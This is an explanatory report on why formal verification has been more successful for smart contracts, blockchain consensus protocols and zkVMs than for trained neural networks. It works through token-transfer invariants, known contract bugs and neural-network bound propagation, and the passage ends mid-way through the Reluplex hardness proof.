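# Why formal verification has been easier for cryptocurrency protocols than for machine-learning models

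## What formal verification is and what it is asked to prove here

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, for every input the specification covers. Designers of chips and safety-critical software have used it for decades. Cryptocurrency developers took it up in the 2010s, and it is now established practice for their most critical code. Researchers began applying it to neural networks, the learned programs behind current artificial intelligence, at about the same time, but they can still prove only narrow properties of small networks.

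### Specification, implementation and proof

A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do, and the implementation is the code that is supposed to comply. *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, in the manual for Ethereum's main programming language, Solidity, describes the specification as "what you did" and the implementation as "how you did it". The specification is usually much simpler. A proof shows that the implementation meets the specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification was the right one.

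Many specifications pair a condition on a program's input with a condition on its output. Logicians write this as $\{P\}\,c\,\{Q\}$, which means that if $P$ holds before the program $c$ runs, and $c$ finishes, then $Q$ holds afterwards. For a function that transfers tokens, $P$ might be that the sender owns at least the amount being transferred, and $Q$ that the sender's balance has fallen by that amount and the recipient's has risen by it. Other specifications cover the whole life of a system. For example, an invariant is a property that holds at the start and after every step the system can take.

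The Solidity manual has a toy example of an invariant. A robot starts at position (0, 0) on an enormous grid and can move only diagonally, one step at a time. The invariant is that the sum of its coordinates, $x + y$, is always even. A tester could send the robot on a million random walks, find an even sum after each, and still have no guarantee about the next walk. A proof covers every walk, however long. The sum starts at 0, which is even. A diagonal step changes each coordinate by one, up or down, so it changes the sum by −2, 0 or 2, and an even sum stays even. Proofs about real systems often likewise show that an invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it, and much of the labour goes into finding an invariant for which the second part can be proved.

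A failed proof can be useful too. If the programmer claims instead that the robot can never reach (2, 4), Solidity's checker disproves the claim with a counterexample, in this case four moves that take the robot there.

### Three families of tools

SMT-based checkers turn the whole question into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The checker gives the solver the code, the assumptions and the *opposite* of the desired property. Any values that satisfy all of these together reveal a bug; if no such values exist, the property holds for every input. Suppose a contract adds two 256-bit whole numbers, and the question is whether the result can be too large to fit. The solver finds $x = 1$ and $y = 2^{256} - 1$, whose sum wraps round to zero. A tester who tried only ordinary sums of money would have missed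 this. Once the programmer requires both numbers to fit in 128 bits, no pair can cause the error. Certora, a company that sells a verification tool for blockchain programs, uses the same method. Its users write rules, and the tool compiles the rules and the program into one formula for a solver to prove or disprove. Sometimes the solver runs out of time without an answer. Solidity's checker then warns of a possible failure. Its designers accepted false alarms because they wanted the checker to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

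A model checker explores the reachable states of a system description, looking for a violation. This suits networks of computers that exchange messages, where bugs may appear only in rare orderings of events. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of verified blockchain protocols (Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich, 2026), describes how the model checker TLC found a run in which Tendermint's procedure for catching up with the rest of the network would fail to finish. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of computers. A consensus algorithm from the storage system Ceph had 206 million states with just four computers. Checkers that visit states one by one typically reach their limit at four to ten computers. Newer ones describe whole sets of states by formulas and pass those to an SMT solver, but they handle only slightly larger systems unless someone supplies an invariant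 or a better abstraction. A check that finds no violation therefore often covers only a small configuration.

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, do not have this limit. The user writes a proof in a formal language, and the software checks each step. Because the proof can use almost any mathematics, it can cover a protocol with any number of participants. Writing these proofs takes a lot of work. According to Bondarev and colleagues, they often need many auxiliary invariants, and a relatively small change to the protocol may require extensive revision.

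Formal verification relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish its claim. In a proof assistant, the main part of this base is the kernel, the small piece of code that checks proof steps against the rules of logic. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, point out that faults in the rest of the software do no harm, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. SMT solvers require trusting more code. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), which moved a hardware proof from solvers to the proof assistant Lean, puts two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, at hundreds of thousands of lines each, and nobody has formally verified them. Some automated provers reduce the trust required by producing a certificate that Lean can recheck, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large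 collaborative effort in algebra, describes.

Even a perfect kernel would not be enough, because the statement it checks is also part of the trusted base. Avigad and colleagues observe that if someone has defined multiplication wrongly, a correct proof that $x \cdot y = y \cdot x$ establishes nothing about multiplication. The formal semantics, which defines mathematically what each instruction of a language does, must also be correct. Card and Marmsoler wrote a semantics in Isabelle for the machine that runs Ethereum's programs and tested it on 25,000 cases from the official test suite. A proof that uses their definition therefore relies partly on ordinary testing.

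### What there is to verify in a cryptocurrency

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. The best-known target for verification is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. It might issue a token, run an exchange or lend against collateral. Some of the properties to be verified are safety properties, which rule out bad events, such as someone sending more tokens than they own. Others are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Ethereum's developer guide, *Formal verification of smart contracts*, gives the example of liquidity, meaning that users can withdraw their money on request, and cites an incident with the Parity wallet in which they could not.

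Contracts run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own instruction set. Ethereum's is called the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). Every participating computer must get the same result from the same instructions, or their records will disagree. A proof about a contract also assumes that the virtual machine follows its formal semantics, so the machine itself is worth verifying.

The contracts run on top of a consensus protocol, the rules by which a blockchain's computers agree on one history. Safety means that honest participants never settle on conflicting histories. Typically, this is proved on the condition that fewer than a third of the participants misbehave, but they may do so in any way, including by coordinated lying. Liveness means that the network keeps reaching new decisions, and it is much harder to prove. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson showed in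 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail. Liveness proofs therefore need assumptions about timing or chance, which become part of the trusted base.

Cryptocurrency protocols also rely on cryptographic code, such as the code for digital signatures, which show that the owner of an account approved a payment. This code must compute the right function without revealing its secrets. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, describes a widely used rule called constant-time, which forbids a program's branches and the memory addresses it accesses from depending on a secret. If they do, an attacker who can observe the program's timing or memory use may recover the key.

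Some newer systems also publish a cryptographic certificate that a program ran correctly, so others don't have to run it again. Avigad and colleagues verified part of one such system, StarkWare's S-two. Its certificate shows that tables of numbers satisfy certain equations. The team proved in Lean that if the equations hold, a valid run of the program exists, except for a negligible chance of an unlucky random value. They did not model all of the code that assembles the equations, so the theorem explicitly assumes that the remaining code is correct.

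### What a trained network is, and three things people mean by verifying it

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and no constant, given the inputs 3 and 4, computes 2·3 − 4 = 2 and outputs 2. Given 1 and 4, it computes −2 and outputs 0. Large networks contain billions of weights, which are set by a training program rather than a programmer. The program adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights are then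 fixed, and the result is a trained network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that people commonly see networks as programs that "emerge from data".

One can still make exact claims about such an object. The standard verification question about a trained network $f$ has the same shape as the token-transfer specification:

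$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

For every input that meets condition $P$, the output must meet condition $Q$. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft on the basis of five measurements. One of its properties is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". A more common property is local robustness, which requires that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Cordeiro and colleagues write it for a particular input $\hat{x}$ as

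$$\forall x:\; \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how far the input may move and $\delta$ how far the output may. Taken over the real numbers, this covers infinitely many variants of one picture. It does not cover the next picture, and it does not require the network's answer to the original picture to be correct.

That is verification of the trained network. People also use "verifying machine learning" for work on the software that trains and runs the network. This software is conventional code, so conventional verification tools apply to it. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, covers both the software and the model, as its title indicates. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes formal methods for critical components of the facilities where models run, which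 could help keep intruders out but would not verify what the model has learned. Sometimes the phrase refers to the larger system that contains a network, such as a car with automatic brakes. The property people most want to verify usually belongs to this larger system, such as whether the car stops for a pedestrian.

Much confusion comes from treating a proof about the training software, the trained network or the program that runs it as a proof about another of the three. Flawless training software can produce a network that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the software only has to fit the network to its training examples. A proof about the network may not hold for the program that runs it, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers and computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition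 (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the organisers had to revise their rules for counterexamples because rounding tolerances could make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

A separate proposal, easily confused with these, is to have AI systems write conventional software along with proofs that it is correct. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety, because conventional software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

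### The contrast and the explanations on offer

This report contrasts cryptocurrency protocols with trained networks. In their competition report, Ladner and colleagues call the literature on verifying traditionally designed systems "wide and successful", but they call network verification "an open problem" despite years of significant effort. Traditional systems include processors and aircraft controls, which had a long head start. Cryptocurrency is a fairer comparison because it is young, with Ethereum going live only in 2015.

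The technical explanation is that contracts and protocols are compact and have exact rules, whereas a trained network consists of learned arithmetic that proof tools cannot easily break into parts. Another explanation is that machine-learning models are harder to specify, since a programmer can write down what a token contract must never do, but nobody has managed to define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. The cultural explanation is that the two fields differ in money, training and habits. A bug in a contract can quickly cost its users a fortune, so the industry pays for proofs, while machine learning developed around measuring average performance on test data. Finally, some doubt that there is much to explain, because less cryptocurrency software may have been verified than it seems. The announcement of a specialist panel, Devcon's *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*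 (2024), acknowledged that the technique had "yet to see wide adoption".

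## The technical explanation: why cryptocurrency code suits proof tools

Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues (2018) argue in *KEVM*, which gave Ethereum's virtual machine a formal semantics, that smart contracts are ideal targets for verification because they are "small, terminating, deterministic programs". Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues (2021) add in *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* that contracts run in an isolated environment and interact very little with anything outside it. On this view, the properties of the programs made verification feasible, and money and habits only determined how much of it people did.

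### What each feature does for a proof

Short code is easier to verify because a proof has to cover every path through the program, and each independent yes-or-no decision doubles the number of paths. Twenty such decisions allow about a million paths, and forty allow about a trillion. Proof tools have ways to avoid visiting each path separately, but *Accessible Smart Contracts Verification* (Corazza, Gavran and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that formal methods still scale poorly to large codebases. Contracts tend to be short, partly because Ethereum charges developers for every byte they deploy. Ethereum's deposit contract, through which people lock up money to take part in consensus, began as about 100 lines of source code.

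Because the network's computers have to agree, execution is deterministic: from a given state, a given transaction always leads to the same next state. Transactions also run one at a time, so a proof need not consider two programs changing a balance simultaneously. To show that an invariant $I$ survives every transaction, it is enough to show that

$$I(s) \Rightarrow I(f(s,t))$$

for every state $s$ and transaction $t$, where $f$ computes the next state. Nobody knows in advance in which order the network will process transactions, but this formula covers every order, because it covers each step from any state in which the invariant holds.

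Ethereum's machine calculates with whole numbers from 0 to $2^{256}-1$. A sum that is too large wraps round, and division by zero gives zero. These rules are odd but exact, and an SMT solver can use the same arithmetic. Familiar laws such as $(x+y)+z = x+(y+z)$ hold even when sums wrap round, but they can fail for floating-point numbers, the rounded fractions that scientific software uses.

Every instruction costs a fee, measured in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction limits how much gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the machine stops and cancels the transaction's changes. Every run therefore ends, so verifiers don't have to prove that it will, which no general method can do for arbitrary programs. Ethereum's developer guide, *Formal verification of smart contracts*, calls termination "arguably a moot point" for contracts, but verifiers may still need to reason about gas,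 because a transaction that runs out of it ends without completing its work. A contract that failed this way every time would never violate a safety property. Proving that users can withdraw their money therefore requires proving how much gas a withdrawal needs. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, did this for WETH9, a token that holders can exchange one-for-one for Ethereum's currency, ether. The resulting formula gave the exact amount of gas needed for all 3,748 real withdrawals in the main comparison.

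The machine also has a small instruction set, with 65 instructions in 2018, and a contract has no operating system or file system beneath it. This makes it practical to write down a rule for what each instruction does. A tool can then work out what a contract does by applying these rules one after another.

Finally, verifiers can check the code in parts. On Ethereum, a contract's stored data can change only through its own code or code that it explicitly borrows. A verifier can therefore prove an invariant about that data by checking one contract rather than every program on the blockchain. The Move Prover, which Dill and colleagues built for the contract language Move, extends this to groups of modules. It identifies the modules that could break each invariant. Once those modules pass, no other module can break that invariant, even one written later.

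### A token transfer, proved and broken

Suppose a token has two holders, Alice with 70 tokens and Bob with 30. The invariant is that the balances add up to the supply of 100. A correct transfer of $n$ tokens looks like this:

```
require balance[sender] >= n
balance[sender]   = balance[sender] - n
balance[receiver] = balance[receiver] + n
```

Let $a$ be the sender's balance before the transfer and $b$ the receiver's. If they are different accounts, their balances afterwards add up to

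$$(a-n)+(b+n)=a+b$$

The $n$ cancels, so one line of algebra covers every possible amount. It also covers a token with more holders, because the other holders' balances stay the same. Neither calculation can wrap around, because the first line of code ensures that $a-n$ is not negative, and $b+n$ is at most $b+a$, which the invariant keeps within the supply. If the sender and receiver are the same account, the second line lowers the balance to $a-n$, and the third adds $n$ to that new balance, which returns it to $a$.

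Now suppose a programmer tidies the code by reading both balances first:

```
a = balance[sender]
b = balance[receiver]
require a >= n
balance[sender]   = a - n
balance[receiver] = b + n
```

If Alice sends Bob 10 tokens, they correctly end up with 60 and 40. If she instead sends 10 to herself, $a$ and $b$ are both 70. The code sets her balance to 60 and then overwrites it with 70 + 10 = 80. With Bob's 30, the total is now 110 instead of 100. Alice has created 10 tokens and can repeat the transfer to create more.

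To find this case, a checker gives an SMT solver the code, the assumption that the balances add up to the supply beforehand, and the claim that they do not afterwards. The sender, the receiver and $n$ are unknowns. The solver treats the balances as a table and applies the standard rule that reading row $j$ after writing a value to row $i$ gives that value if $i=j$ and the old contents otherwise. This creates two cases. If the sender and receiver differ, the claim reduces to $a+b \neq a+b$, which is impossible. If they are the same, the account ends with $a+n$ tokens, so any $n$ from 1 to $a$ breaks the invariant. With starting balances of 70 and 30, one solution is that Alice sends herself 10 tokens.

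Random tests could easily miss this. An Ethereum address is a 160-bit number, so two random addresses coincide with probability $2^{-160}$, or about 1 in $10^{48}$. If the tester also picks $n$ at random from all 256-bit numbers, $n$ will almost certainly exceed Alice's balance, and the contract will reject the transfer. A good tester would use a few addresses and small amounts, and would soon find the bug, but this depends on guessing where the problem might be.

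When an account pays itself, even correct code cannot satisfy the natural specification that a transfer lowers the sender's balance by $n$ and raises the receiver's by $n$. In an example by Dill and colleagues, the transfer function rejects transfers in which the two accounts are the same.

Real tokens have had equally simple bugs. Hildenbrandt and colleagues describe HackerGold, a token whose programmer typed `=+` instead of `+=`, so the code replaced the receiver's balance with the transferred amount instead of adding to it. In the example above, Bob would drop from 30 tokens to 10 on receiving 10. Auditors had read the code and judged it secure. Testing missed the error too, because the result is correct when the receiver starts with nothing.

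### Proofs about the virtual machine and a contract

Hildenbrandt and colleagues wrote their semantics in K, a framework for defining programming languages. From a single definition, K produces an interpreter, which runs programs, and a verifier, which proves properties of them. The team could therefore test the definition before relying on it, and it passed Ethereum's official suite of more than 60,000 tests. The first release took about two months of light work by two developers, then three months of heavy work by four. The team then used the definition to verify token contracts written in two different languages.

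The test suite is a benefit of the consensus requirement. Ethereum's developers need thorough tests because disagreements between implementations of the machine have accidentally split the blockchain. Anyone who writes a semantics can use the same tests. Baek's semantics, written in Lean, passed all 34,205 test cases that concern only the rules in force since May 2025.

*End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract*, by Park, Zhang and Rosu, describes how the K semantics allowed a team to verify the deposit contract. The contract summarizes its deposits with the root of a Merkle tree, a binary tree in which each parent node contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the two nodes below it. The root therefore depends on every deposit. The tree has room for about four billion deposits, too many to process each time, so the contract stores only two lists of 32 hashes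 and calculates the root from those. The team proved that this shortcut gives the same root as building the whole tree.

The engineers first proved the algorithm correct on an abstract model of the source code. Then they proved that the compiled program, about 3,000 instructions long, follows the model step by step. Compiler errors could not undermine the result, because the second proof was about the compiler's output. The work took seven person-weeks, two for the algorithm and five for the compiled program. The engineers had doctorates in formal methods, and they wrote about 1,000 lines of specification for 100 lines of source code.

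An unsuccessful proof attempt exposed a bug in code that the team had read and thought correct. They could not complete the proof without assuming that the tree was not full. In a small tree with four places, four deposits produced the root of an empty tree. The code reads one binary digit of the number of deposits for each level of the tree. A four-place tree has two levels, so the code reads only the last two digits of four (100), which are the same as those of zero. Nobody could have triggered the bug in practice, since there is not enough ether for the four billion deposits needed to fill the real tree, but the developers fixed it.

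A more serious problem came from the compiler, which set aside a fixed amount of gas for one operation. If Ethereum had later increased the gas required for that operation, the contract could have stopped accepting deposits. The team noticed this only after the contract's developers had reviewed the specification with them.

This proof covered the compiled program within a single transaction. It relied on K's prover, the semantics, the specification and some steps the team had proved only by hand. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (Cassez, 2021) gave a new proof of the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

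In 2026 Baek used AI agents to write proofs that extended the guarantee to whole histories of the deployed contract, which by then was a version written in a different language. After a fresh deployment, the contract's storage reflects exactly the deposits that went through, in order, whatever valid blocks follow. This result depends on Baek's semantics matching Ethereum. It applies to the live contract only if the contract's current storage, which reflects more than 2.5 million deposits, meets the theorem's starting condition. Baek describes how to check this but has not run the check.

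### A language designed for proof

Alice's payment to herself is an example of aliasing, in which two names refer to the same piece of memory. In most languages, a verifier must allow for any two references being aliases, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Dill and colleagues avoided much of this by building their prover for Move, a language that Meta's engineers had designed with verification in mind. At any moment, Move allows either one reference that can change a piece of data or any number that can only read it, so the prover can replace references with plain values. Two account addresses can still be equal, so the example token needs its check.

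Move was first used in Diem, Meta's blockchain project. Diem's core code had about 8,800 lines, plus 6,500 lines of specification, and the prover could check all of it in a few minutes. The prover ran automatically alongside the ordinary tests, and developers could not merge a change that failed. The largest module had 32 invariants and 171 conditions on its functions, and took about seven seconds to check. These results depend on the correctness of an SMT solver and of the prover's translation of programs into formulas. Dill and colleagues had not yet fully proved one step of that translation correct.

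In *Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (2025), Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini come close to a controlled test of the technical explanation. They wrote the same three contracts in Solidity and in a dialect of Move, and considered 66 properties. One contract is a bank, which should always hold at least as much money as it owes its customers. In Solidity, a customer's credit is a number that the programmer must keep consistent with the money the bank holds. Proving the property requires reasoning about a sum over an unlimited number of customers, which is hard for the tools. In Move, the credit *is* the money, and the language does not let a program duplicate or lose it, so the property holds automatically.

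The researchers and the contracts were the same for Solidity and Move, so differences in money or training cannot explain this result. The tools did differ, and the Certora tool used for Solidity could express some properties that the Move Prover could not. But the bank example depends on the difference between the languages, and it suggests that a program's design can determine whether a property is hard to prove or needs no proof.

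### Consensus protocols

A consensus protocol lacks several of the features that make contracts easy to verify, because it involves many computers, some of them dishonest. But it has few rules, and its safety can often be proved by counting votes. If there are 100 participants and a decision needs 67 votes, two conflicting decisions would need 134 votes, so at least 34 participants would have to vote for both. Honest participants never do this, so conflicting decisions are impossible if no more than 33 participants are dishonest. The same argument works for 100,000 participants.

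It also gives accountable safety, which means that if two conflicting histories become final, the signed messages identify at least a third of the participants as responsible. *Technical Report* (2025) describes a project to check this property for 3SF, a protocol designed for Ethereum. The team specified 3SF in TLA+, a language widely used for consensus algorithms, and chose one of the newer model checkers that use an SMT solver.

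Real implementations involve much more than the counting argument. The Beacon Chain is the part of Ethereum that tracks who takes part in consensus, how they vote and whom to punish for cheating. Cassez, Fuller and Asgaonkar (2021), in *Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain*, used Dafny to prove that a large and critical part of the Beacon Chain's Python reference implementation is free of runtime errors, the kind that crash a program. They found several issues and proposed verified fixes. This result is weaker than a proof that honest participants never settle on conflicting histories. It also applies only to the reference implementation, while the network runs on separately written software.

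Other teams have proved safety itself. *The Cross-Domain State Preservation Functor* (2026) lists a Rocq proof of safety for PBFT, a classic protocol, and a proof of safety and liveness for the payment network Stellar.

### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

Ethereum's computers check a new block by rerunning all its transactions. The plan is for them to check a short certificate instead, like those StarkWare's S-two produces. A program that runs code and produces such a certificate is called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. A flaw in a zkVM could let an attacker produce a valid certificate for a false claim, such as a balance they do not have.

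The security of these systems depends on algebra. For example, two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. Suppose someone cheats by submitting the wrong polynomial, and the checker compares it with the right one at a point chosen at random from $q$ possible points. The checker will miss the difference with probability at most $d/q$. If $d$ is a million and $q$ is $2^{128}$, that is less than 1 in $10^{32}$. A complete system combines many such steps, and a proof must show that the total chance of error remains negligible. These proofs are long and easy to get wrong, but there is little doubt about what they need to establish.

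The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes a project to verify the most critical parts of this cryptography. The work covers hash functions, the specification of a virtual machine called leanVM, and the equations behind a system that combines many signatures into one. The central library, Lean's *ArkLib*, contains definitions and proofs for the building blocks of certificates, and related libraries deal with attackers who use randomness and with the equations that encode a program. As of August 2026 the collection of verified components was still growing, and neither organisation's description reports a finished proof of a complete zkVM. Developers write many certificate-producing programs in Rust, so checking them against ArkLib's specifications also requires tools that translate Rust into Lean.

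### What resists proof even here

Gas guarantees that a loop will end, but not that its result will be right. A solver can follow a loop through a fixed number of rounds, and some tools stop there. To cover any number of rounds, someone has to supply an invariant. Park and colleagues give the example of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$. It starts with a total $s=0$ and a counter $i=1$, and each round adds $i$ to $s$ and then 1 to $i$. The invariant is

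$$s = \frac{i(i-1)}{2}$$

The invariant holds at the start, and each round preserves it. The loop ends when $i=n+1$, so the total is $n(n+1)/2$. A tool can check this quickly, but finding the invariant is again the hard part for a less familiar loop.

Calls to unknown contracts are harder because when a contract sends ether to another contract, the recipient's code runs before the sender's code continues. In July 2023, attackers used this against several pools of the exchange Curve. Baek reproduced the mechanism with small numbers on the code behind three of the pools. An attacker holds all 2,000 of a pool's tokens and asks to cash in 200. The pool reads the supply, 2,000, and sends the attacker some ether. The attacker's code then makes a new deposit, for which the pool creates 106 tokens. When the withdrawal resumes, the pool uses an outdated figure, as the code did in Alice's payment to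 herself. It subtracts 200 from 2,000 and records a supply of 1,800, although the attacker holds 1,906 tokens.

The pools' source code included a lock that should have blocked the second call, but a faulty compiler gave each function its own lock. A proof about the source code would not have revealed this. Baek proved that in a later pool, built with a corrected compiler, the lock works whatever the other contracts do.

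Often there is no such lock, and the result depends on what the other contract does. A verification tool must then assume that the other contract might do anything, which leads to false alarms. Certora lets users list the possible contracts, but Bartoletti and colleagues point out that this takes considerable effort and that the guarantee does not cover unlisted contracts.

Proof tools also struggle with nonlinear arithmetic, in which unknowns multiply each other. No algorithm can settle every such question about whole numbers. For 256-bit numbers the possibilities are finite, but checking them can take impractically long. Decentralised exchanges such as Uniswap depend on this arithmetic. A Uniswap pool holds reserves of two tokens and sets its prices so that the product of the reserves does not fall. If it has 100 of each and a trader puts in 10 of the first, the trader receives about 9.07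 of the second after a 0.3% fee, and the product rises from 10,000 to about 10,003.

Investors own shares in the pool, so Baek proved a version of this that takes the number of shares into account. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the reserves and $T$ the number of shares, and let a prime mark their values after a step. While any shares remain, and as long as an optional fee is switched off,

$$r_0\, r_1\, T'^2 \le r_0'\, r_1'\, T^2$$

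This means $\sqrt{r_0 r_1}/T$, a measure of the reserves behind each share, never decreases. The proofs about this contract take 95,581 lines of Lean, compared with 15,221 for WETH9. Multiplication explains only part of the difference, since the Uniswap contract is also more than three times as long as WETH9 and calls other contracts.

Economic incentives are even harder to capture. Baek's inequality does not guarantee that investors will make money. Depending on market prices, they can still end up worse off than if they had kept their tokens. Interactions between contracts can also create opportunities for attack. If a lending contract values collateral at an exchange's current price, someone could distort that price with a large trade, borrow more than the collateral is worth and keep the money, even though both contracts followed their specifications. Those who decide the order of transactions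 can also profit by choosing an order that favors them. A proof that ruled out all such schemes would need to model every market and strategy available to an attacker. Even Baek's narrower result assumes that the two tokens never report an unexplained drop in the pool's balance, which Baek has not proved for any real token.

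## The technical explanation: why trained networks do not suit proof tools

Trained networks are hard to verify because a very large number of simple arithmetic steps interact, and nothing in the weights helps a verifier deal with them a few at a time. Networks do meet several of the criteria that favour smart contracts. They typically have no loops, so every run ends, and they call no unknown code. A ReLU network only multiplies by fixed weights, adds, and replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formal semantics of its exact arithmetic would fit on a page.

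### How a verifier bounds a network

The question for the verifier is whether $Q(f(x))$ holds for every $x$ that satisfies $P(x)$. For an image classifier, $f$ gives a score $f_j$ to each label $j$, and the usual property is local robustness. If the network gives the picture $\hat{x}$ the label $c$, robustness means that

$$\forall x:\; \|x-\hat{x}\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x)\ \text{ for every } j \neq c$$

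The condition on the left lets every pixel change at once by up to $\epsilon$. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical $\epsilon$ is 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Robustness leaves out most of what people want from a classifier, but it is easy to write down.

A verifier cannot run the network on infinitely many pictures, so it uses bound propagation. It computes a guaranteed range for each unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute ranges for the second, and continues to the output. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition for the method's soundness: the range computed for each operation must contain every output the operation can produce. If everything in the final range satisfies $Q$, so does the network. If not, the network may still satisfy $Q$, because the range may include outputs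 the network never produces.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this happens:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that $y \le 1.5$ by bounding each ReLU separately. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim. It ignores the fact that the two units share an input, so it allows both to output 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once.

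Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of $x$ recovers this fact and proves the property. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and $y=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and $y=-x$, which is again at most 1.

A ReLU is undecided when its input range includes both positive and negative numbers. Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so $k$ of them can produce up to $2^k$ cases. Ten can produce up to about a thousand cases, and 300 up to about $2\times10^{90}$. Checking every case would be impractical for all but the smallest networks.

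Better bounds make many of the splits unnecessary. If a ReLU's input $z$ runs from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. When we add the two bounds, $x$ cancels, leaving $y\le1$. This proves the property without splitting, because bounds written as formulas in $x$ preserve the two terms' shared dependence on $x$.

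Lower bounds involve a choice. Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Take

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

which rises from 0 as $x$ increases and levels off at 0.5. Suppose the property is $g\le0.6$. With the upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second,

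$$g\le\frac{x+1}{2}-\alpha(x-0.5)$$

This bound can reach 1 with $\alpha=0$ and 1.5 with $\alpha=1$. The best choice, $\alpha=0.5$, lowers it to 0.75, which is still too high. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases. If $x$ is negative, both units output 0, so $g=0$. Otherwise the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and choosing $\alpha=1$ gives $g\le x-(x-0.5)=0.5$. The second unit is still undecided in this case, but it doesn't need to be split.

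α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, does this on a large scale. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. If the resulting bound does not prove the property, the tool turns to branch and bound. It splits an undecided unit, bounds both halves, discards any half in which the property now holds, and splits what is left again. Discarding a half after the first few splits can remove an astronomical number of cases at once. The β in the name refers to a way of using splits deep inside the network. "This hidden unit is on" does not correspond to any simple range of inputs, so the tool adds the condition to its bound with an adjustable weight and tunes that weight too. All of this runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases in parallel. Nothing guarantees that enough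 cases will disappear before time runs out.

### Aircraft networks and a hardness proof

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and two colleagues published *Reluplex*, which extended an SMT solver with rules for ReLUs. The solver first satisfied the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLUs, then repaired units whose outputs did not match their inputs. It split a unit into separate cases only if the unit repeatedly needed repair. Dill later worked on the Move Prover for smart contracts, so at least one expert has applied solver-based verification to both kinds of system.

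*Reluplex* describes tests of its solver on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases and had a counterexample in 47. The tools have improved a great deal, but these networks were tiny even in 2017.

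*Reluplex* also proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. The first half of the proof shows that a "yes" answer is quick to check. Given which units are on and which are off at the violating input, the network becomes linear, and standard methods for linear constraints can find such an input in polynomial time.

The second half shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three parts each. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only when $a=0$, $b=0$ and $c=1$, so the unit

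$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$$

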